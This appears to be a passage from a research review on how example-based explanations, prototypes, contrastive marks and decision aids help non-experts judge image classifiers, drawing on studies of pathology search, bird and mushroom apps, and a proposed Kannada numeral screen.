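SMILY, a prototype from Google, lets pathologists search for similar images of tissue and tell the search what to look for. Cai, Reif and colleagues designed these controls with three pathologists over several months, as they describe in *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (2019). SMILY does not give a diagnosis, so its results do not explain a classifier's answer, but it retrieves neighbours in the same way as example-based explanations and shows them with their earlier diagnoses.

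The three pathologists wanted the most similar images from *different* diagnostic categories, so that they would not miss an alternative diagnosis. One of them called this a safety net and asked, "what else could this look like?" They asked for these contrasting examples without any prompting from research on explanations.

They also wanted to decide which kind of similarity counted. According to *Similar Image Search for Histopathology* (2019), the tool's technical evaluation, SMILY finds images that resemble the query in tissue features, organ and cancer grade. These do not always go together, and an image from the right organ may show the wrong grade. SMILY therefore has three tools for refining a search:

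1. The pathologist can crop the query to one region, such as a single gland, and search for that alone.
2. The pathologist can mark some of the results as good examples. SMILY averages their representations and searches again from that average.
3. The pathologist can move a slider to ask for more or less of a named feature, such as fused glands, which help to distinguish grade 3 from grade 4 prostate cancer.

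For the sliders, two pathologists marked which of 100 images contained each feature. A simple classifier then found the flat surface that best separates images with the feature from images without it, and the direction at right angles to that surface, $V_c$, became the direction of "more" of feature $c$. If $q$ is the query's position and $\alpha$ is the setting of the slider, the new search starts from

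$$q'=q+\alpha V_c$$

The network stays the same. About 20 marked images per feature gave nearly the same direction as the full set. When pathologists rated the results without knowing which search had produced them, their ratings for the presence of the requested feature rose from 2.6 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale.

Twelve other pathologists then each assessed six prostate images on which earlier experts had disagreed, three with SMILY and three with an ordinary ranked list of similar images. They trusted SMILY more, rated its results more useful for diagnosis (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7) and said they would be more likely to use it in practice (5.6 against 2.7). Their diagnoses were not measurably more accurate with SMILY, but 36 assessments with each version could have revealed only a large difference. Cai and colleagues say that detecting a small one would take a full clinical trial.

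The pathologists' comments show that they could judge whether a neighbour's resemblance to the query mattered, which a novice could not. One dismissed a result as "a red herring" because the resemblance was irrelevant. Others were less sure. When the search kept returning a condition that one pathologist had not considered, they began to wonder whether the mistake was their own or the search's. To find out, participants cropped out the tissue they suspected of skewing the results and ran the search again. If the surprising results disappeared, the search had probably been responding to that irrelevant tissue.

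An English speaker could crop a Kannada numeral just as easily, but would not know which stroke to remove. Similarly, anyone can drag a slider marked "fused glands", but only someone who knows that fusion separates one grade from the next can interpret the result. Novices could at least learn from the slider names which features specialists care about, though everyone who tested SMILY was a pathologist.

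Refining a search can also mislead an expert. Some pathologists felt reassured when each round of refinement brought more similar images with the diagnosis they had in mind. But a search from marked examples ignores the original query. If a pathologist marks two images of grade 3 cancer, the next results will resemble those two, and many are likely to be grade 3 whatever the patient has. Such results therefore give almost no evidence about the patient's grade. One participant had a similar worry about the sliders, that the results merely reflected the participant's own interpretation. Cai and colleagues name confirmation bias as a risk, although they found no sign that SMILY had made decisions worse.

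### Mushroom picking

People who use classifier apps to identify plants, fungi and animals may know very little about them. The journal version of *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* points out that mistakes with mushrooms can be fatal, and two experiments have used mushroom picking to test explanations.

In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues gave one group both examples and heatmap-like explanations of an AI's answers. This group made better decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately than the group without explanations. Because it received both kinds of explanation, the result does not show how much the examples contributed. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) compared different kinds of explanation and found that nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall.

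These results are more favourable to neighbours than those from the experiments with bird species, possibly because of the differences that Humer and colleagues found between individual mushrooms. Explanations helped most when they gave people a reason to doubt a wrong answer or trust a right one. As with the ImageNet photographs and the dog breeds, neighbours probably expose some confusions and hide others, so a good average result can hide the cases where a mushroom picker most needs a warning.

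Leichtmann and colleagues also expected people who knew more about mushrooms to do better, and found no such effect. This seems to contradict the importance of domain knowledge, but it may only mean that few participants knew enough to recognise the AI's mistakes. Teaching people how the AI worked made no difference either, which fits the idea that knowledge of AI cannot replace knowledge of the domain.

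### What users of a bird app want

Merlin, a phone app with over a million downloads, identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. In *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 of its users for about an hour each. Seven knew little about birds, six knew a moderate amount and seven knew a lot. Within each group, some worked with AI and others knew almost nothing about it.

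The interviewers showed three of Merlin's actual identifications. One was right, one was a mistake that an experienced birder might also make (a marsh wren identified as a house wren), and one was a mistake that no person would make. Each came with four kinds of explanation: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of named features with scores, and prototypes like ProtoPNet's, with boxes marking the matching parts of the user's photograph. All the explanations were mock-ups, because Kim and colleagues had no access to Merlin's models.

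Participants found the similar photographs easy to understand but disagreed about whether they were useful. Four, all with at least a moderate knowledge of birds, said the photographs would help them decide whether to trust an identification because they could make the comparison themselves. Eight, including three of those who knew little about birds, called the photographs uninformative, and one of the three said, "This kind of tells you nothing." These counts are only suggestive, because there were few participants and those who did not raise a point may still have agreed with it.

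Some participants said they would feel more confident if the examples looked like their own photograph. But the examples can also look like the photograph when the classifier has mislabelled an image near the boundary between classes. One participant, who knew a lot about both birds and AI, saw this problem and warned that for difficult birds the examples would "open the door for user error".

Merlin already lists the birds that best match the user's input, with photographs of each. When the list contains several species, it resembles the display of one example from each likely class that helped people reject wrong bird labels in the laboratory. Merlin shows the same photographs of a species whatever the user uploads, and two participants preferred them to the nearest neighbours because someone had chosen them for their quality. The two participants had no experimental evidence for this preference,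 but typical photographs of several candidate species may well be more useful to a non-expert than close neighbours from one species.

Fourteen participants liked prototypes best, including four of the seven who knew little about birds. They liked seeing which part of the bird to look at, and some said birders teach one another the same way. Others found that a box could be ambiguous or mark something unhelpful, such as the feet, which seldom distinguish species. The *HIVE* experiment showed that people may like prototypes without being able to catch mistakes with them.

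Twice as many participants wanted to learn from explanations (14) as wanted to use them to decide when to trust the app (7). A learner who accepts a convincing explanation of a wrong label may later misidentify the same species without the app, so the mistake can do more harm than the single error counted in an experiment. Two participants raised this concern themselves, and one added that such users might submit false records, which could make the app worse if it learned from them.

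### How people use and test an app

An explanation that works well in an experiment may have little effect in an app if most people never open it. Participants in an online experiment see an explanation on every screen and must look at it to do the task. Merlin's users were curious about the app's AI, but half said they would not go to much trouble to find out more. One preferred not to know how it worked, so as not to "ruin the mystique", but wanted the app to indicate when a match might not be exact, or to name only the family when it could not identify the species.

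People who use an app, however, can collect evidence that an experiment does not offer. Two of Merlin's users had shortened a recording or removed its location to see whether the answer changed. Four had played it sounds that did not come from birds, such as the calls of other animals or their own imitations. One of the four knew little about birds or AI, and had not known that Merlin used AI. This test requires no knowledge of birds, because users know when they made a sound themselves. It can reveal that the app sometimes gives a confident answer when no bird made the sound, but not whether it confuses similar species, which is where a non-expert most needs help.

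How much harm a mistake does also depends on why someone wants the identification. *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), a companion paper based on the same interviews, describes two hypothetical situations that interviewers gave participants. In one, a vet must identify a sick bird's species to treat it. In the other, game show contestants win or lose money by identifying birds and may use only one source of help. A wrong name that does no harm on a walk could keep the sick bird from getting the right treatment, so the same display might be good enough for a walker but not for a vet.

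The interviews cannot show how often Merlin's users accept a wrong identification, because nobody recorded the true species of the birds they had photographed or heard. The sample also included only people who were still using the app, 11 of them several times a week, so it excluded anyone who had given up on Merlin after a few bad identifications.

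## Choosing, displaying and testing examples for non-experts

Merlin's users wanted explanations for different purposes, and no single set of examples serves all of them. Someone who has to judge an answer needs evidence about the true class, so the examples should carry their true labels and come from more than one class. A developer who wants to understand the model needs the neighbours that the network treats as similar, even if they look odd to a person. A learner needs clear members of each class first and borderline ones later. Matching examples to purposes is an inference, but the baseball experiment supports it, since the same neighbours made people better at predicting the program's answers and worse at labelling photographs.

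*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation in a study of 628 people. One kind only justified the AI's choice, while the other explained how that choice differed from the one a person would probably have made. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making more, without reducing accuracy. A bird app could apply this by showing the species a beginner would probably name next to its own answer. That species might not be the classifier's second choice, because beginners may confuse birds that the network separates easily.

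Designers should first consider whether non-experts need to judge the classifier's answers at all. For the bird classifier, accepting every answer gave better results than having people judge the answers with either kind of example, when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one were treated as equally bad. Examples for judging answers are worth providing when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm, or when users see only the doubtful cases.

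### Similarity that people can see

Lay people labelled many more images correctly when Liu and colleagues chose the examples with a network matched to human judgements of similarity. The neighbours this network finds do not explain the original classifier, but a developer who keeps that classifier could still use the matched network to illustrate each class, with the caption "Examples of *nālku*" instead of "Why the program chose *nālku*".

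The caption matters because people read more into explanations than they contain. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked the information they wanted, participants often made up a plausible answer without noticing. Some took a curve showing how the score changed with one feature as evidence of that feature's importance. Giving them more explanations did not reliably correct these mistakes.

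In an online experiment with 316 people, Xuan and colleagues then tested a chatbot that pointed out what an explanation could not show and supplied another explanation that answered the question. Participants became better at recognising unsupported conclusions. The explanations concerned features, not training examples, but a user who sees three similar *nālkus* and concludes that the label is right makes much the same mistake. It is therefore sensible to add a sentence about the limits of the examples, although this is inferred from a test of other explanations on lay people.

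### Typical members, the range of a class and the nearest rival

Ford and Keane found that non-experts shown typical members of the predicted class rejected wrong labels more firmly than those shown close neighbours. Showing the range of the class may also help, but this is inferred from how participants in Qiu and colleagues' study chose teaching examples. Examples from other likely classes helped non-experts catch wrong bird labels, but also led them to reject more correct ones.

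Combining these examples carelessly can mislead. In the numerical example, cases below 5.0 belong to class A and the rest to class B. If cases are spread evenly, the typical A lies at 2.5 and the typical B at 7.5. The table shows how far four possible examples are from the two queries, both of which the classifier labels A.

| Example | Distance from 4.8 (A is right) | Distance from 5.3 (A is wrong) |
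|---|---|---|
| Typical A, at 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Nearest A, at 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Nearest B, at 5.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Typical B, at 7.5 | 2.7 | 2.2 |

If the screen shows only the typical A, both queries look rather unlike it, and the user has almost as much reason to doubt the right answer as the wrong one. Adding the nearest B is even more misleading for the query at 4.8, because it makes that query look much more like a B than an A. The comparison is fair only if the screen shows the same kinds of example from both classes. Then the query at 4.8 is closer to class A for both the nearest and the typical examples. The query at 5.3 is equally far from the two nearest examples and closer to the typical B, so the user has a good reason to doubt its label.

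This geometric argument is a simplification, because images vary in more than one direction. But it gives a rule for the display, which is to pair typical members with typical members and nearest examples with nearest examples.

### Prototypes or boundaries

Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, argue that designers should rely more on prototypes. They discuss tabular data, such as loan applications, where most explanations list the importance of each feature or describe a change that would reverse the decision (a counterfactual). They say people classify things by comparing them with a typical member, so explanations based on a boundary impose a "translation tax". They expect users to look more closely when a prototype clashes with their own idea of the class. They also point out that a counterfactual may describe an impossible case, such as a ten-year-old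 with a PhD.

The last objection applies to artificial counterfactuals but not to real training images of another numeral, which cannot be impossible in this way. The first objection is only partly right about how people classify, since the 1978 experiment with geometric forms showed that individual items, including those from the other class, also affect people's answers. The expected clash also depends on the user already having an idea of the class. An English speaker has no idea what a *nālku* looks like, so they can only compare the prototype with the query.

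That comparison can work well. On the numerical scale, picking the closer of the two typical members amounts to using the halfway point between them, 5.0, as the boundary, and that is the true boundary. But if class B ran only from 5 to 7, its typical member would be at 6 and the halfway point at 4.25, so the correct answer for the query at 4.8 would look wrong. Two prototypes imply the correct boundary only if the classes vary about equally, which a non-expert cannot know without seeing the range of each class.

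Karolczak and Stefanowski report no user experiment and acknowledge that the cognitive benefits of prototypes remain largely unproven in high-stress use. They want prototypes to complement other explanations, as a quick check that leads to closer inspection when something looks wrong. One inference is that a display for non-experts could show typical members first, then the nearest rival. They also warn that using real cases as prototypes may reveal who is in the training data. This is a concern with patient data, though hardly with handwritten digits.

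### Marking the features that differ

A person who cannot read a script may compare the wrong parts of two symbols, and a box can direct attention to the right ones. The method that Kenny and colleagues tested with ImageNet photographs finds matching boxes as follows:

1. It scores each region of the query for its importance to the network's answer and puts a box around the highest-scoring one.
2. It searches the 50 nearest training images for similar regions, leaving out any region less than a fifth as important as the top region of its own image.
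3. It puts the second box around the region whose representation is closest to that of the first.

To check that such regions matter, they covered these regions in the training images and trained the network further. In a version that divides images into irregular patches, accuracy on birds fell to 45.86%, compared with 61.55% when they covered random patches. The difference was much smaller on ImageNet (65.68% against 68.41%).

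These boxes mark what the query has in common with the predicted class, so they support the label. In the user study, they made some ambiguous errors seem more correct. The researchers deliberately chose familiar classes, such as snails and lemons, so the participants knew the domain. The closest evidence from non-experts is the experiment with boxed patches of birds, in which people caught more errors but also rejected more right answers.

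A user who has to choose between two classes would probably gain more from seeing where they differ. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes a way to find such differences. It divides up the margin between the network's scores for two classes, $P$ and $Q$, among visual concepts extracted automatically from the images. For a network with a single layer of weights between features and output, the same idea takes a simple form:

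$$s_P-s_Q=\sum_i x_i\,(w_{i,P}-w_{i,Q})+b_P-b_Q$$

The small network from the explanation of twin systems has weights (3, 0) for class A and (0, 2) for class B. A query with features (2, 2) scores 6 for A and 4 for B, a margin of 2. A box around only the first feature shows why the network chose A. Marking the second feature as well shows the strongest evidence for B, which a user needs to see to doubt the answer.

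The calculation shows which features separate the classes for the network, which may not be the features that actually separate them. Someone who knows the domain should therefore check the marks before non-experts see them. The recommendation to mark differences for non-experts is an inference.

### Stating uncertainty

The evidence for stating uncertainty as a confidence percentage is weak. In the experiment with wild bees, people who saw the network's confidence agreed with more of its wrong labels than people who saw only the label. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared explanations with and without a confidence figure, which appeared only when the AI was uncertain, and found no significant difference on any measure. Chen and colleagues recommend showing a record of how often similar answers proved right in tests. This may be more useful, but that is an inference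 from their theory.

Another way to convey uncertainty is to present arguments both for and against an answer. In a 2026 experiment with language models, Palod and colleagues calculated "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with an argument for the answer and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. The paper describes one-sided explanations as raising false trust, but by its own definition they lowered it, because they increased acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones.

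Hearing both sides helped more on problems that participants thought they could solve with more time. False trust on those problems was 35.7% with both sides and 51.0% with no explanation. On problems they could not solve, it was 45.9% with both sides and 54.3% with no explanation, and the model's full reasoning trace did slightly better than both sides, at 43.9%. Someone judging an unfamiliar script is in this second situation. The experiment did not test training examples, so it supports showing examples from a rival class only by analogy.

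### "Cannot tell" and referral

A person who has looked carefully and still cannot decide should be able to leave the decision to someone who can. Suppose an accepted error costs $L$, referring a case to an expert costs $c$, and $p$ is the chance that the label is right, given everything on the screen. Referral is the better choice when

$$(1-p)\,L>c$$

If accepting an error is five times as bad as making a referral, the user should refer any case with more than a 20% chance of error. Few people will work this out for themselves, so the program could recommend referral whenever its test record shows an error rate above 20%.

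The evidence for a "cannot tell" button is indirect. In the 2025 Kannada experiment, about one rating in seven was presumably neutral, which suggests that people would use the button. One of Merlin's users also wanted the app to name only the family when it could not identify the species. Neither observation shows that people would refer the right cases to experts. If they referred mostly correct classifications, the button would take up experts' time and catch few errors.

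### Prompts to think before accepting

Other aids change when users see an answer. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient they thought had the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, right 75% of the time, offered suggestions with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. Some people saw the suggestions immediately. Others had to ask for them, make their own decision first or wait 30 seconds. Researchers call such obstacles cognitive forcing functions. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

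| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a prompt to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance considerably but left overall accuracy almost unchanged. A quarter of the AI's suggestions were wrong, so the gain on those questions alone would have raised overall accuracy by nearly five points. It rose by only one point, which implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right. People also rated the designs with prompts as more complex. On the full task, which included the replacement, only people who enjoy effortful thinking improved reliably when the AI was wrong.

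All the participants knew something about food, and the prompts let them use that knowledge before or instead of following the AI. Without the AI, they would have got about half of these questions right. A person who cannot read Kannada has much less relevant knowledge to use, so a prompt may help them less unless the screen also shows what to compare.

Adding several prompts is probably unwise. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested two prompts on 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. Asking people to identify a plan's hidden assumptions reduced over-reliance most, without adding to their mental effort. People preferred being asked what would happen if a step changed. Combining the two prompts may be ineffective or even harmful.

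### Teaching users where a classifier fails

Examples can also prepare users before they start work. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, choose cases that teach people when to rely on an AI. Their method assumes that a learner remembers each case and applies its lesson to similar ones. It adds one lesson at a time, choosing the case $z$ and the limit of similarity $\gamma$ that would most reduce the joint errors of person and AI:

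$$(z,\gamma)=\underset{z_i,\;\gamma'}{\arg\min}\;L\bigl(D\cup\{(z_i,\gamma')\}\bigr)$$

Here $D$ is the set of lessons chosen so far and $L$ is the total error that would remain. In the version tested on people, each lesson could cover only cases where the same advice (answer yourself or leave it to the AI) was best.

Participants worked through nine lessons on answering questions about short texts. After each answer they got feedback, saw two contrasting cases from the edge of the region and wrote down a rule. They then got 15 new questions, which they could answer themselves or hand over to a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The 50 people who had lessons scored 58.2 for overlap with the correct answer, and 50 people without lessons scored 57.6. The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the untaught group could see the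 AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Half of the taught group wrote accurate rules, for example that the AI was good at a particular topic. That half scored 62.8, and the other half scored 53.5. Mozannar and colleagues take this as a sign that the right lessons help, but the people who found the rules may simply have been better readers.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023), a follow-up, used a language model to describe each region. People then looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with an AI's help. Those who had the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who did not. Accuracy with the lessons fell to 79.9% when the screen also showed recommendations about when to use the AI. The lessons made no difference on exam-style questions.

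Both studies tested lay people, but on subjects they could recognise, and participants handed cases to an AI rather than to an expert. A lesson such as "the AI is bad at questions about football" helps only people who can recognise such questions. For an unfamiliar script, the lesson could refer to the label on the screen, such as "when the program's label is *nālku*, the symbol is sometimes an *aidu*" (the Kannada five). Anyone can apply that lesson, though its value to non-experts is only inferred.

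### A redesigned Kannada screen

Ford and Keane show an unusual *nālku* in which the top curve and the end stroke are not clearly separated. Suppose a clerk who cannot read Kannada is checking numbers from scanned forms, and the network labels a similar symbol *nālku*, with *aidu* as its second choice. The following redesign is an untested proposal, and its figures are invented.

1. The symbol appears without the program's answer, above one row of examples headed "*nālku* (4)" and another headed "*aidu* (5)". The order of the rows varies, so it does not give the answer away.
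2. Each row has a typical member, two correct but unusual members that show the range of the class, and the member closest to the symbol by a measure matched to human judgement. A Kannada reader has checked all the labels.
3. A box on every picture marks the end of the top curve, if a Kannada reader confirms that the numerals differ there. The caption reads "*Nālku* usually has a gap here."
4. The clerk chooses the row that looks more like the symbol, or "cannot tell".
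5. The program's label then appears, with the note "In tests, 70 of 100 answers like this were right. The examples show what the numerals look like, not whether the program is right."
6. The clerk accepts the label, rejects it or chooses "cannot tell". A Kannada reader deals with every symbol that the clerk does not accept.

The clerk should see this screen only for doubtful answers. Out of 1,000 answers from a 96% accurate classifier, 40 are wrong. If the 100 answers with the lowest confidence include 30 of those errors, the clerk checks 100 symbols, 30% of which are misclassified. The other ten errors go unchecked.

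Whether the clerk adds anything depends on how much more often the clerk accepts right labels than wrong ones. If an accepted error is five times as bad as a referral, a label should be accepted only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Only 70% of these labels are right, so without the clerk they should all go to the Kannada reader. In the bird experiment, people who saw contrasting examples accepted right labels about 1.57 times as often as wrong ones. If the clerk did equally well, about 79% of accepted labels would be right, just short of the threshold. The ratio would have to be at least 1.7 for the Kannada reader's saved time to outweigh the harm from accepted errors.

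### A test of the redesign

A test could randomly assign people who cannot read Kannada to four groups, all of which see the program's label and its test record.

| Group | Examples on the screen | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | None | Shows whether examples help at all |
| Prototype only | One typical member of the predicted class | Shows whether a simple display is enough |
| Ordinary neighbours | Three nearest examples of the predicted class | Repeats the original display |
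| Redesign | Two matched rows, with marks and a first choice | Tests the complete proposal |

All participants should have the same three response options, including "cannot tell". The redesign changes several things at once, so if it does best, later tests would have to remove the marks, the first choice and the second row separately to find out which matters.

The symbols should be a random sample of the doubtful answers that the clerk would see in practice, with their natural error rate of 30%. A random sample also includes odd-looking symbols that the network has labelled correctly, which an experimenter choosing by hand might leave out.

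The error rate largely determines how many people the test needs. To detect a fall in accepted errors from 50% to 40% at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, each group has to judge about 384 wrong labels. If each person sees 40 symbols, 12 will have wrong labels, so each group needs at least 32 people. The real number should be higher, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If the screen were meant for all answers, with an error rate of 4%, the same test would need at least 240 people per group.

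The results should give the shares of labels accepted, rejected and marked "cannot tell" separately for right and wrong labels, because combined measures change with the error rate. For example, if people responded as they did in the experiment by Palod and colleagues, but a tenth of the answers were wrong instead of half, false trust would fall to about 7% with arguments on both sides and 9% with no explanation.

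Participants should also be able to lose money. Palod and colleagues paid a fixed fee plus 25 cents for each correct judgement. Deducting five times as much for an accepted error as for a referral would match the clerk's job more closely, and the amount participants had left would measure how well each display worked.

Testers can then collect ratings of helpfulness and trust, but these should not decide which display is best. *Perceived System Predictability* provides a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels. In an experiment with 200 people and a program that classified the sentiment of texts, explanations changed how predictable the program felt but not how often people predicted its output correctly. When the program was made more random, people predicted it less accurately but did not find it less predictable. If people decide as well with one typical *nālku* as with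 two rows of examples, the simpler screen is the better choice, even if they prefer the fuller one.
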